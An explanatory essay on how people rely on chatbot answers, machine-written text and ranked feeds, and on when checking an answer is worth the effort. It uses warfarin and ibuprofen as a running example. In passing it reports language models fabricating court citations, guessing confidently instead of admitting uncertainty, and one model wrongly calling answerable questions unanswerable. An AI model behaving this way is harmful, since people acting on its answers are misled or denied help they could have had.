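# Human judgement and reliance on AI answers, AI-generated content and algorithmic feeds

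## What it means to delegate a judgement to a machine

Researchers who study reliance on artificial intelligence examine when people act on a machine's output, when they check it first, and how well they tell good output from bad. The output may be a chatbot's answer, an AI-generated text or image, or the order of posts in a feed. Psychologists and engineers were asking such questions about autopilots and alarms long before chatbots existed, and much of the field's vocabulary comes from that work.

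Suppose a person who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, has a sore back and asks a chatbot whether they can also take ibuprofen. Usually they should not, because the combination raises the risk of bleeding. They then open an article about ibuprofen that a machine may have written, and later scroll a social media feed ordered by software. None of this is unusual. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 34% of US adults said they used chatbots for health matters, and 22% for information about treatments. HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026) covers a Gallup survey in which 46% of people who had recently used AI for health information had asked about the side effects of medication.

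The machines are good and very widely used. ChatGPT alone has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), and some subscribers now have agents that sign in to websites and, once the user confirms, pay for purchases. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that on demanding financial, medical and legal questions, the models of August 2026 gave answers with a factual error 62% to 68% less often than an earlier model. The difficulty for users is therefore the occasional bad answer among many good ones.

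### Truth, origin and omission

The person with the sore back could ask of anything on the screen whether it is true, who or what made it, and what it leaves out. People often treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to the others. For example, they may conclude that an article is unreliable because a machine wrote it, or that it tells them all they need to know because they found no errors in it.

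Machine-written text can be accurate. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* compared chatbot answers about 20 cancer drugs with a counselling centre's fact sheets. Accuracy averaged 92.7% for Microsoft's Copilot and 97.6% for Google's Gemini. Four of the 471 answers contained none of the relevant information, so the researchers could not score them for accuracy.

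Work done by people can contain errors. *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models* (Blotske, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) criticises a widely used dataset of drug interactions that researchers built from a drug database and medical abstracts. The dataset lists warfarin and Coumadin as having no relation, but Coumadin is a brand name for warfarin, so a patient who took both would be doubling the dose.

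A text can fail its reader by leaving out something important even if every sentence is true, and checking each sentence won't reveal the omission. In *LABEL*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) sampled three approved uses and three contraindications (conditions in which a patient must not take the drug) for each of 574 drugs. Wikipedia's articles named 20% of the uses and 10% of the contraindications. Both figures are low partly because the matching was strict (a mention of liver disease did not count as a mention of cirrhosis), but the same rule applied to both, and official US drug labels showed no such gap. An earlier audit by Kupferberg and Protus, cited in *LABEL*, found no incorrect statements in Wikipedia's articles on five cholesterol drugs, but frequent omissions of contraindications and interactions.

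The answer to one of the three questions sometimes affects the answer to another. If a post in the feed says that a stretch cured the writer's back pain, it can be true only if the writer is a real person.

### Acting on an answer

Reliance means acting on a machine's output, whether or not doing so is justified. A person who asks a chatbot whether to take ibuprofen relies on the answer if they take the drug because the answer was yes, or don't take it because the answer was no. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that reliance is a behaviour and not a feeling. Trust makes reliance more likely, but a person in a hurry may act on an answer they only half believe.

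Overreliance is accepting an output that is wrong, as when a person takes two drugs together because of a chatbot's false answer that they mix safely. Underreliance is rejecting an output that is right, as when a person ignores a chatbot's correct warning because chatbots make things up. Both errors occur among the same people. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, teams missed 3.9% of their chances to gain from correct advice, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right.

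The more common error is not necessarily the more harmful one. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) argues that overreliance is worse in community health work. A health worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on her training, supervisors and peers, whereas one who acts on a wrong answer may give the wrong dose. That seems right for her, but it depends on having a decent fallback. In the Gallup survey, 14% of recent users of AI for health information said they had been unable to pay for a doctor's visit. The argument also depends on the rejected answer not being a warning. The person on warfarin is in as much danger from dismissing a correct "no" as from believing a false "yes".

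Verifying an answer means testing it against something else, such as a source, a calculation or one's own knowledge. Here that could mean reading the leaflet in the ibuprofen packet or asking a pharmacist to look the pair up. Blotske and colleagues point out that standard interaction software finds every interaction in its database. The three language models they tested, all now old, picked the interacting pair out of a list of four to six drugs in 69% to 80% of cases.

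Asking a chatbot the same question again is a poor way to check its answer. In *Can I Take Another Dose?*, Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026) put 230 consumer-style questions about painkiller doses to eight models, five times each. The most consistent model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra, repeated its most common verdict in 93.6% of runs on average, but that verdict matched the human label on only 54.8% of the questions. Many of its errors were cautious verdicts that information was missing when the question contained enough. A user who asked five times would still have ended up much more confident than the answers justified.

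### Offloading, surrender and automation bias

Cognitive offloading means handing a defined task to a tool while still judging the result. The psychologists Risko and Gilbert introduced the term in 2016. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) illustrates it with a calculator, which does the arithmetic while the person stays in charge of the problem. Someone is also offloading when they ask a chatbot for the active ingredients of a cold remedy and then compare them with the warnings on their warfarin leaflet.

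Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, distinguish offloading from cognitive surrender, which they define as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own intuition or reasoning. In their account of offloading, a person thinks, consults the machine, and thinks again before answering. In surrender, the person has at most a brief intuition before adopting the machine's answer. The person on warfarin, for example, types the question, reads "yes" and swallows the tablet.

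Overreliance means accepting a machine's wrong answer, while surrender means accepting an answer with little scrutiny, whether or not it is right. Someone can surrender to a correct answer and be better off for it. Shaw and Nave say that surrender is not inherently irrational, since deferring to a statistically superior system may be the best available policy. A person can also think hard about a wrong answer, fail to find the flaw and accept it, which is overreliance without surrender.

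Automation bias is an older and narrower idea than surrender. It is the tendency to follow an automated aid when other available information contradicts it. A person shows this bias if the leaflet open on the table lists warfarin among the medicines to avoid, and they still follow a chatbot's answer that an occasional tablet does no harm. Surrender doesn't require such a conflict, because the person may never have looked for any evidence.

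### Why fluent wording is weak evidence of truth

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that learns statistical patterns from an enormous amount of text and then generates its reply piece by piece. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces false statements to both stages of the model's training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns what text usually looks like. It masters spelling and grammar because their patterns recur in every document. But no pattern predicts a stranger's birthday, and if the date appears once or never in the training text, the model has little to learn from and can produce a well-formed sentence with the wrong date.

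"Why Language Models Hallucinate" treats a language model as a classifier that sorts statements into valid and invalid. It shows that a pretrained model's error rate when generating text is at least about twice its misclassification rate, minus some correction terms that are small in the cases of interest. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the error rate should be at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

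Post-training, a later stage of training, removes many of these errors but not all. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests developers use to judge their models. Most give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that guesses outscores one that admits uncertainty. Human raters also contribute to the problem, since they tend to prefer responses that agree with them, as *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes. However, the same review cites evidence that larger models have usable internal signals of how likely they are to be right. The wording of their answers does not reliably reflect those signals.

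Fluency would be good evidence of truth only if true answers were more fluent than false ones. The combination of warfarin and ibuprofen is well documented, so a current chatbot will very probably get it right. A rare pair of drugs may barely appear in the training text, yet the chatbot's answer can be just as fluent. Many chatbots now search the web before answering, which helps, but a search can only return what people have written down. Rayeed and colleagues found that the small models they tested used contraindications just as well as benefits when the retrieved passages stated them, but too often the passages left the contraindications out.

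Mimicry is speech, text or images that suggest competence, sincerity or human authorship but lack it, whoever produces them. Ibrahim and colleagues describe "expert mimicry" in language models, which occurs through citations, structured responses and an assertive tone. They recall the lawyers who filed a court brief citing six cases that a model had made up. A salesman who recites pharmacological terms he does not understand is also mimicking expertise.

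### Why a feed's omissions are invisible

In algorithmic curation, software selects and orders what a person sees. In a typical social media feed, the software gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the person follows and many from strangers. It uses past behaviour to predict how likely the person is to click on each post, watch it to the end, share it or reply. It then combines those predictions into a weighted score for each post and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. The weights reflect what the company wants more of. Accuracy affects the ranking only if the company adds a measure of it to the formula.

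Suppose a pharmacist's post about blood thinners and painkillers scores slightly below a video of a back stretch, and the user stops scrolling before reaching the post. Nothing on the screen shows that it was left out. A reader can find gaps in an article by comparing it with another, but finding gaps in a feed would require the list of candidate posts, which the company holds. Users also cannot tell from the feed whether this selection changes what people believe, which is a question for field experiments.

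A chatbot's summary involves some of the same selection. Karandeep Singh, a health AI officer quoted in AP's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026), welcomes it as an "executive summary" that spares people from combing through 10, 20 or 30 links. The summary does save that work, but users no longer see the links it leaves out unless they search for themselves.

### What a study would have to observe

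No single method covers all of this. Formal arguments show what a sensible person would do under stated costs, but not what people actually do. Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of advice because the experimenter decides which answers are wrong, but the experimenter usually picks the tasks and error rates too. Records of real use show ordinary behaviour, but rarely whether the answer was right or what the user did next. Surveys record what people say they do. Field experiments on feeds change the ranking for real users and measure the effects, while detection tests measure whether people can tell machine-made items from human ones. Studies of large collections of speech and text track whether people's language is becoming more like that of machines, and training trials test whether a habit can be taught and whether it lasts.

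Measuring reliance alone is harder than it looks. If a system is nearly always right, people who accept everything will score well without any discernment, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) deals with this by recording the person's answer both before and after the advice, which separates four outcomes:

| Person's first answer | Machine's advice | Person's final answer | Outcome |
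|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Unchanged | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Changed | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Changed | Correct reliance on the machine |
| Wrong | Right | Unchanged | Underreliance |

The scheme has no category for people with no initial opinion, and people asking about two medicines usually have none. Asking for a first answer also makes people do some of the thinking they would skip in surrender, so the measurement may reduce the surrender being studied.

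Studies also often fail to record whether people check the AI's answers. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) acknowledges that its AI was almost always wrong, by design, and calls for later studies to measure verification directly, since a person who relies less on the AI may or may not be consulting anything else. An ideal study would therefore follow people through decisions that matter to them, using a machine that errs about as often as real ones do. It would record what they believed beforehand, if anything, which sources they opened and for how long, what they decided, and how mistakes and needless checks affected them. For a feed, it would also need to record the posts that the ranking kept off the screen.

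## When checking an answer is worth the effort

Most of a current chatbot's answers are right and every check takes time, so a person who verified everything would waste most of the effort. A person who verified nothing would now and then pay dearly for it. The choice depends on four quantities:

- p, the chance that the answer is wrong
- q, the chance that a check catches the error if there is one
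- L, the loss from acting on a wrong answer
- c, the cost of checking

A check prevents a loss only if the answer is wrong and the check reveals the error. If p is the probability that the answer is wrong, q is the probability that the check reveals a wrong answer, and L is the loss from relying on a wrong answer, then a check saves p × q × L on average. It is worth making when this saving is greater than c, the effort of checking, measured in the same units as L.

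Suppose a chatbot tells a traveller that they can change planes in a certain country without a visa. If the answer is wrong, the airline will not let them board and they will lose their $500 ticket. Checking the embassy's website would take time that they value at $10, and because the site is confusing, they would catch a wrong answer only four times in five (q = 0.8). If 5% of such answers are wrong, checking saves $20 on average and costs $10, so the traveller should check. If 1% are wrong, it saves only $4, so they should not. Checking is worth the effort when more than 2.5% of such answers are wrong.

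| Chance that the answer is wrong | Better choice | Wrong answers acted on, per 100 questions | Average total cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Check | 1 | $15 |
| 2% | Don't check | 2 | $10 |
| 1% | Don't check | 1 | $5 |

At an error rate of 5%, five answers in 100 are wrong, and the traveller catches four by checking and acts on the fifth. At 1%, the traveller no longer checks and acts on the one wrong answer. The traveller therefore acts on the same number of wrong answers in both cases, but not checking saves $10 and cuts the total cost from $15 to $5. At 2%, the traveller acts on twice as many wrong answers as at 5% and is still better off. The number of wrong answers people act on is therefore a poor measure of how well they use a machine, unless the cost of avoiding those answers is also reported.

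The size of the loss often matters more than the error rate. If the person on warfarin puts the cost of a serious bleed at $50,000, a $10 check with the same q is worth making even when only one answer in 4,000 is wrong. The same check is never worth making for a mistake that would cost $12, whatever the chatbot's error rate.

This assumes that checking never leads anyone to reject a right answer. Suppose the embassy's confusing website leads the traveller to reject 2% of right answers, and that each needless change of plan also costs $500. At an error rate of 5%, these mistaken rejections cost $9.50 per check on average. Adding the $10 of effort brings the total to $19.50, nearly as much as the $20 that the check saves.

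### When to overrule the machine

The easiest way to check an answer is to compare it with one's own opinion. Suppose a machine is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions and a person on 70%, and their errors are independent, so the machine is no more likely to err on the questions the person gets wrong. In 1,000 questions, they would disagree on 320. The machine would be right on 285 of those and the person on 35, so the machine would be right in about 89% of disagreements. A person who always insisted on their own answer would get 700 questions right, compared with 950 if they always accepted the machine's.

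A disagreement still raises the chance that the machine is wrong from 5% to 11%, while agreement lowers it to about 2%. With the traveller's figures, a visit to the embassy's website costs $10 and would save about $44 on average after a disagreement, but only $9 after an agreement. A traveller with an opinion of their own should therefore look for outside evidence when the chatbot contradicts them, and otherwise accept its answer. This works only if they formed the opinion before reading the answer.

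Overruling the machine without further evidence makes sense when the person is more likely to be right on that particular question, even if the machine is more accurate on average. Someone who does poorly on questions about drugs in general may still know which tablets they took this morning. If the person is right about that 99% of the time and the machine 95%, the person is right in 84% of the cases when the two disagree.

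In medical diagnosis, an AI system may now be more accurate than the person most likely to check it. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents question a simulated patient, order tests and dispute one another's conclusions. On 304 hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system's diagnosis was right 83.2% of the time. General physicians, who could consult reference materials, were right 36.1% of the time, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. On 325 emergency cases, the system scored 80.3% and the physicians 46.8%. If the system's and physicians' errors on the hard cases were independent, the system would be right and the physician wrong about nine times as often as the reverse. If both tend to fail on the same cases,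 the ratio is even higher.

The comparison somewhat favours the AI. Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica* points out that specialists or whole teams would normally handle such cases, but the study included neither. Simulated patients also can't be physically examined. But the AI's advantage doesn't depend on Microsoft's elaborate set-up, since GPT-5 with a short prompt solved 78.9% of the hard cases. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors in a separate study by Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, which included real emergency patients' cases.

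In a hard case, comparing the AI's diagnosis with a general physician's own first impression is a weak check. A biopsy is a much stronger one, because its result doesn't depend on whether the physician would have thought of the disease.

### How often chatbots are wrong

Nobody knows p for the answer on the screen, but a person can sometimes find out the base rate, meaning how common wrong answers are among answers of the same kind. Two tests from 2026 give some figures. For *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), Suzgun, Shen and colleagues asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC reports over two weeks in February. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots and AI search tools the kinds of questions that voters had before the US midterm elections, as reported in NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers.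 Their answers can mislead voters* (2026).

| Kind of question | Answers that were wrong | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Same-day news, multiple choice | 12% (from 4% to 31%, depending on the chatbot) | Suzgun and colleagues |
| The same, in Hindi | 21% | Suzgun and colleagues |
| Same-day news, no options to choose from | 29% to 30% | Suzgun and colleagues |
| News questions that contain a false detail | 30% to 81%, depending on the chatbot | Suzgun and colleagues |
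| How and when to vote | 14% wrong or outdated | NPR |
| All election questions | 5% with a clear factual error, 11% with a clear error or a misleading claim | NPR |

The news figures are probably too high for today's chatbots, because all six models in the audit came out in 2025 or earlier. The scoring was also strict. A BBC Hindi article put Indians at 7% of the world's merchant sailors, and an answer of 10–12%, taken from English-language reports, counted as wrong. In nearly a third of the errors, the chatbot similarly answered from a source on the same topic that gave different details. Such an error would not have harmed someone who only wanted a rough idea. On the other hand, most people don't give a chatbot five options to choose from. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the options from one day's questions, accuracy fell from 87% to about 71%.

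The differences between kinds of question should last longer than the rates. The largest difference came from mistakes in the question. For example, the BBC had reported an estimate by the Center for Progressive Reform that the White House had started or completed 53% of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government. The researchers asked for the Heritage Foundation's figure instead, and a chatbot that answered "53%" had missed the wrong attribution. GPT-5 accepted such false details 64% of the time. The questions were deliberately tricky, with 100 for each of four chatbots, so the results don't measure how often ordinary use goes wrong. But people do misremember names and sources, and those who know least about a subject are the most likely to make these mistakes.

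In the election test, accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude gave wrong or outdated information on one in three voting questions, Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten. Anthropic, which makes Claude, told NPR that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it had compared that interface with the web version and found similar results. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

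Some wrong answers do more harm than others. Of the answers about voting, 13.9% were wrong or outdated, but the nonprofit judged that 5.9% of all the answers had errors that could make a voter miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Suppose that reading the official election website settles the matter and takes time worth $3. At a 5.9% risk, checking is worthwhile for anyone who would pay more than about $50 to avoid losing their vote.

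Old base rates can mislead in the other direction. AP's *Chatbots' inaccurate, misleading responses about U.S. elections* (2024) reports that election officials and AI researchers rated more than half of chatbots' election answers inaccurate in early 2024. The questions and scoring differed from those used in 2026, so the two results don't form a trend. Still, anyone whose opinion of chatbots hasn't changed since 2024 is probably rejecting many correct answers.

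### What a citation is worth

The news audit gives no reason to lower p because an answer comes with links, though many people take a list of sources as a sign that an answer is reliable. GPT-5 cited at least one source in 97.8% of its responses and came fifth of six in accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often, in 84.7% of responses, and came third. Across the six chatbots, the rank correlation between citing and accuracy was 0.31, which could easily be due to chance. Six chatbots are too few to rule out a link, and comparing chatbots can't show whether one chatbot's cited answers are better than its uncited ones.

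Opening the links a chatbot cites is one way to check its answer, but not always a good one. Claude 4.5 Sonnet put the budget of a Canadian television series at C$3.6 million per episode and cited the *Harvard Independent*, which had reported about $3.6 million. According to the BBC, the budget was less than C$5 million, or about 3.6 million US dollars. A reader who opened the *Harvard Independent* link would have seen what looked like confirmation of the wrong figure. Another article the chatbot listed gave the amount in Canadian dollars, so a reader who opened both might have caught the mistake. The value of q depends on which source a person uses to check the answer, and the source that led to the chatbot's mistake is a poor choice.

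### Rare errors are easy to miss

Even a careful check may become less effective as the machine improves and its errors become rarer. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for a tool in pictures of overlapping objects. People missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one and 30% when 1% did, according to Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota's *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025).

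The effect also appears among professionals. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. With these added, about 1% of the images showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 images in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed. The laboratory also differed from the clinic in that the radiologists knew they were in a study, but one would expect them to take more care with what they believed were real patients.

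Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people could still tell them from other things about as well, but they were much more inclined to answer that there was no target. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which suggests the published results exaggerate the effect somewhat.

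Haste may explain some misses of rare targets. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), misses fell sharply when people could correct their last response, but later experiments with X-ray images of luggage did not reproduce this improvement. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most misses to drifting attention. Planting extra targets, as in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, may help.

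People can miss most errors when errors are very rare. In a baggage-screening game described in Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 is wrong, acting on it would cost $50,000, and checking an answer costs $10. A check that catches 92% of errors prevents an average loss of $46 per answer. One that catches 27% prevents an average loss of $13.50, only $3.50 more than the check costs.

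None of these studies involved chatbots. The effect probably applies most to checks such as reading through a long answer for anything that looks wrong, which is much like searching luggage for a knife. It probably applies less to looking up two drugs in an interaction database, because the person has a definite entry to compare with the answer. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments that gave feedback after every trial, whereas chatbot users often never learn that they missed an error. How often people choose to check at all is a separate question that experiments would have to answer.

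### Errors that nobody has a reason to find

Suppose 10,000 travellers get the same answer about the visa, with a 1% chance that it is wrong. Checking would save each of them $4 on average but cost $10, so nobody checks. If one traveller could check and warn the others, that $10 would save the group $40,000 on average. When each person considers only their own savings, the whole group can miss an error that any of them could have found.

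Comparing chatbots does not always reveal an error they share. In the news audit, all four companies' chatbots gave similar wrong answers to Hindi questions, apparently because their searches favoured the same kind of English-language source. Real travellers differ, and someone with more at stake may check and complain, so errors in popular answers have a fair chance of being found. For less common questions, organisations need to check on everyone's behalf. The election test does this, and its cost is tiny when spread over all the voters who might benefit.

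### Deferring to experts

People faced the same choice with human experts, and philosophers disagree about how they should make it. In *Epistemic Dependence*, John Hardwig (1985) argued that relying on others is often unavoidable and rational. One of his examples is a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done or checked the whole experiment alone. If physicists have to take parts of their own results on trust, other people can hardly avoid it. Hardwig concluded that someone can have good reason to believe a claim without having the evidence for it, if they have good reason to think an expert has it. In the formula, c is usually high and q is usually low for a layperson who examines the evidence alone.

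In Hardwig's cases somebody does have the evidence, while a language model can produce a sentence that nobody ever had grounds to believe. This difference doesn't seem to be a decisive objection, since people rightly rely on a thermometer with a good record even though it has no reasons for its reading. The more serious gap in the argument is that a layperson can't use it to work out which sources deserve this trust.

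Alvin Goldman (2001) took up that problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, which considers a novice who hears two experts disagree. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence the novice could use: the experts' arguments, their interests and biases, their track records, the agreement of other experts, and appraisals by people qualified to judge them. A chatbot user can still check track records and outside appraisals, and can get some evidence from the other three.

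Goldman defends track records because a novice can often judge a prediction after the event even if they could not have made it. Anyone can see whether an eclipse arrives on the day an astronomer named. A chatbot user can likewise keep a tally of the answers they later had reason to verify. But twenty right answers in a row show, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below about 14%. Showing that it is below the traveller's break-even point of 2.5% takes about 120 answers without an error, all on similar questions, and the company may replace the model before the user gets that far. An auditor can ask 120 questions in a day, so an outside audit is more practical, as long as it covers the current model and the kind of question the user asks.

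To judge what interests may lie behind an answer, a user can ask who published the pages it draws on. NPR reports that political campaigns now write material specifically for chatbots to pick up and repeat. Goldman argues that agreement between experts adds weight only if they reached their views at least partly independently, so a disciple who would repeat anything the teacher says adds nothing. Suzgun and colleagues found that chatbots drew on noticeably different sources, so a second chatbot adds more than such a disciple would, but the Hindi results show that it is not fully independent. A second chatbot helps most when its answer conflicts with the first, because at least one of the two must then be wrong.

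The experts' arguments are the least useful of the five here. Goldman suggested that a novice who cannot follow a technical dispute might notice which expert answers objections more quickly and smoothly, but admitted that this could reflect debating skill. A chatbot answers almost every objection quickly and smoothly, even when it is wrong.

Dan Sperber and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that people have mental mechanisms for monitoring what others tell them. This monitoring takes less effort than any of these tests. They compare it to walking down a busy street, where pedestrians trust one another not to collide but keep a loose watch, and pay closer attention when somebody looks careless or aggressive. Listeners watch the source for signs of incompetence or ill will, and the content for conflicts with what they already believe. If this works, it gives people a rough estimate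 of p for each answer with almost no effort, so they can reserve the more laborious checks for suspicious answers.

It probably works less well on chatbots, which rarely hesitate the way a bluffing person might. A conflict with existing beliefs is still a useful signal, as in the calculation about disagreement, but only for people who already know something about the subject.

Kourken Michaelian objected in 2013 that people are poor at detecting even each other's lies, and that most of what they hear is reliable because most speakers are honest. Sperber replied that speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant. If Sperber is right, and if companies respond to their users as speakers do to their hearers, then chatbots are accurate partly because some users notice errors and complain. Each user who sensibly stops checking would then slightly reduce the pressure on companies to keep chatbots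 accurate.

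## Why an inattentive reader cannot tell sense from imitation

The vigilance that Sperber and colleagues describe takes little effort, because people notice when a claim conflicts with something they believe. But they have to take in the claim first, and a person who is skimming often doesn't.

In *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*, Sarah Constantin (2019) describes reading samples of text from GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI had just announced. They looked like ordinary news stories, fiction and homework when she skimmed them, but did not make sense when she read them closely. One sample, in the style of a science press release about the discovery of unicorns, said that a scientist had named them after their "distinctive horn", but the next sentence gave them four horns. It then suggested that they descended from a human and a unicorn, which does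 not explain where the first unicorn came from. Some people Constantin knew could find nothing wrong with the samples even when they tried.

Constantin argues that because the samples looked normal to a skimming reader although they made no sense, such a reader cannot be testing for sense. Skimming readers match the style and a few key words to kinds of writing they know, and they accept anything with the right style. She also says that failing to take in a paragraph feels the same whether the paragraph is sound or empty. When it is sound, the reader assumes the fault is their own. That assumption was fairly safe when people wrote every paragraph, but it became less safe once machines could produce empty ones for almost nothing.

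The claim that the two experiences feel the same rests on Constantin's introspection alone. It also covers two failures, not paying attention and not knowing the subject. Rereading can help with the first but does little for the second. Constantin's own lapses were of attention. She noticed the absurdities in a sample about Spanish history, which interested her, but none in a sample about video games, which didn't.

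Such lapses are common. *Eye-movement markers of mind wandering during reading* (2025) cites research in which people's minds wandered during 20% to 40% of their reading time. *Demotivated, but still attentive* (2025) cites evidence that people's minds wander less when the topic interests them, as Constantin found. It also cites a meta-analysis in which people whose minds wandered more understood less, though the correlation was modest (−0.21). Making a text harder to read did not keep people's minds on it.

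### Humility or null

Readers who don't understand a passage usually assume that it is true and that they are missing something. Constantin calls this "default to humility". She proposes "default to null" instead, in which readers treat the passage as if they had never read it.

Suppose someone on warfarin wants to know whether they can take ibuprofen, and finds this sentence in an article: "Ibuprofen may displace warfarin from albumin and raise the unbound fraction, but clearance rises in proportion, so the effect is transient." They recognise the drug names and the word "transient". If they default to humility, assuming that a passage they can't follow is sound, they conclude that experts have found that the effect passes, and they take the ibuprofen. If they default to null, treating the passage as having told them nothing, they still don't know whether they can take it, so they ask a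 pharmacist.

The paragraph is roughly right that the two drugs compete for the same protein in the blood. But the main reasons for avoiding the combination are that ibuprofen also irritates the stomach and interferes with clotting. Humility would therefore have harmed this reader even though the paragraph was true and a pharmacologist could have written it.

Defaulting to null means assuming that a text is meaningless, which is different from disbelieving it. One commenter on Constantin's essay had met so much human nonsense that they tended to do this when a text didn't quite make sense to them. Whether that is reasonable depends on how much the reader knows, because experts can count their confusion against a text and laypeople mostly can't. Suppose that 10% of the paragraphs on a website are empty. A layperson who fails to follow 60% of the empty paragraphs and 60% of the sound ones learns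 nothing from being confused, since the chance that a confusing paragraph is empty is still 10%. If an expert fails to follow 80% of the empty paragraphs but only 5% of the sound ones, the chance that a paragraph that confuses them is empty rises to 64%.

### Talking by association

People can also sound as if they understand something when they don't. Constantin draws on *Better Babblers*, an essay by the economist Robin Hanson, which describes writing as knowing which words go together. A writer picks a first word, then a second that fits the first, then a third that fits both, and so on. A machine can learn the simplest of these patterns, which Hanson calls low-order correlations, by counting words in a large collection of text. Simple correlations don't capture knowledge that depends on a deeper structure of concepts.

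After eighteen years of grading essays, Hanson believes that the median student mostly learns correlations: which words to use, which go together and which sound good. He calls talk based on such correlations babbling, and finds it in small talk, inspirational lectures and pundits' remarks on subjects they don't understand. He thinks it still has some value, since it can comfort and entertain.

Hanson and Constantin both rely on their own experience as evidence. Constantin had interviewed job applicants who all struck her as bright, but most could not solve a simple mathematical problem. The few who could had not seemed any brighter in conversation. Two commenters replied that they could usually tell how intelligent someone was from a chat. Constantin suggested that they might ask more probing questions than she does when she is trying to be friendly. If so, they disagree less than it seems,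 because a conversation can reveal understanding only when someone asks questions that test it.

Hanson noticed that most students get an exam question wrong when the correct answer differs from the one that familiar associations suggest. For example, suppose that flats in a city rent for $2,000 a month and the council bans rents above $3,000. Will the ban cause a shortage of flats? Economics courses link rent ceilings with shortages, so a student who has learned only the link will say yes. But no landlord was charging more than $3,000, so the ban changes nothing for now.

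A student who suspects a trick could also answer "no" without knowing why. The examiner can guard against this by asking a second question about a city with the same $3,000 ceiling, where flats would otherwise rent for $3,500. The standard answer there is that a shortage will follow, because more people want flats at $3,000 than at $3,500 and fewer landlords offer them.

| How the person answers | Flats rent for $2,000 | Flats would rent for $3,500 |
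|---|---|---|
| By association | Shortage | Shortage |
| By suspecting a trick | No shortage | No shortage |
| By understanding | No shortage | Shortage |

The same two questions work on a candidate for a housing policy job, who may talk fluently about incentives and distortions for an hour. The interviewer could add a third question, asking at what rent the answer changes. Knowing the vocabulary won't help the candidate work out an answer like "$3,000", which takes no special vocabulary to state.

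A current chatbot will very probably get all three right. A price ceiling above the market price is a standard exercise, and a student who had drilled it would get them right too, so the examiner needs an unfamiliar case to test either the student or the chatbot. Chatbots still fail some questions of this type, such as Suzgun and colleagues' news questions containing a false detail. A model can reason well about rents and still rely on association when it says who published an estimate. Users mainly need to know how often the chatbot gets such questions right in their subject. If it nearly always does, it hardly matters to them whether that counts as understanding.

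Hanson predicted that as machines got better at babbling, people would avoid sounding like them. They might do this by making deeper sense, or just by cultivating odd personal styles and insider jokes. Only studies of speech and writing can show whether people have moved away from the machines' style or towards it.

### Errors that attentive readers miss

Psychologists had been studying shallow reading for decades before GPT-2. Their best-known example is the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Most people answer "two", including people who know that it was Noah. Erickson and Mattson reported this "Moses illusion" in 1981. Bohan (2007), in *Depth of Processing and Semantic Anomalies*, recounts that their participants read the questions aloud, so they had seen the word, and that 81% still missed the error about Moses. But the wrong name has to suit the subject.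 Almost nobody accepted a question about Nixon and the ark. In another study Bohan describes, nearly 90% of people said that a man can marry his widow's sister, although a man must be dead to have a widow.

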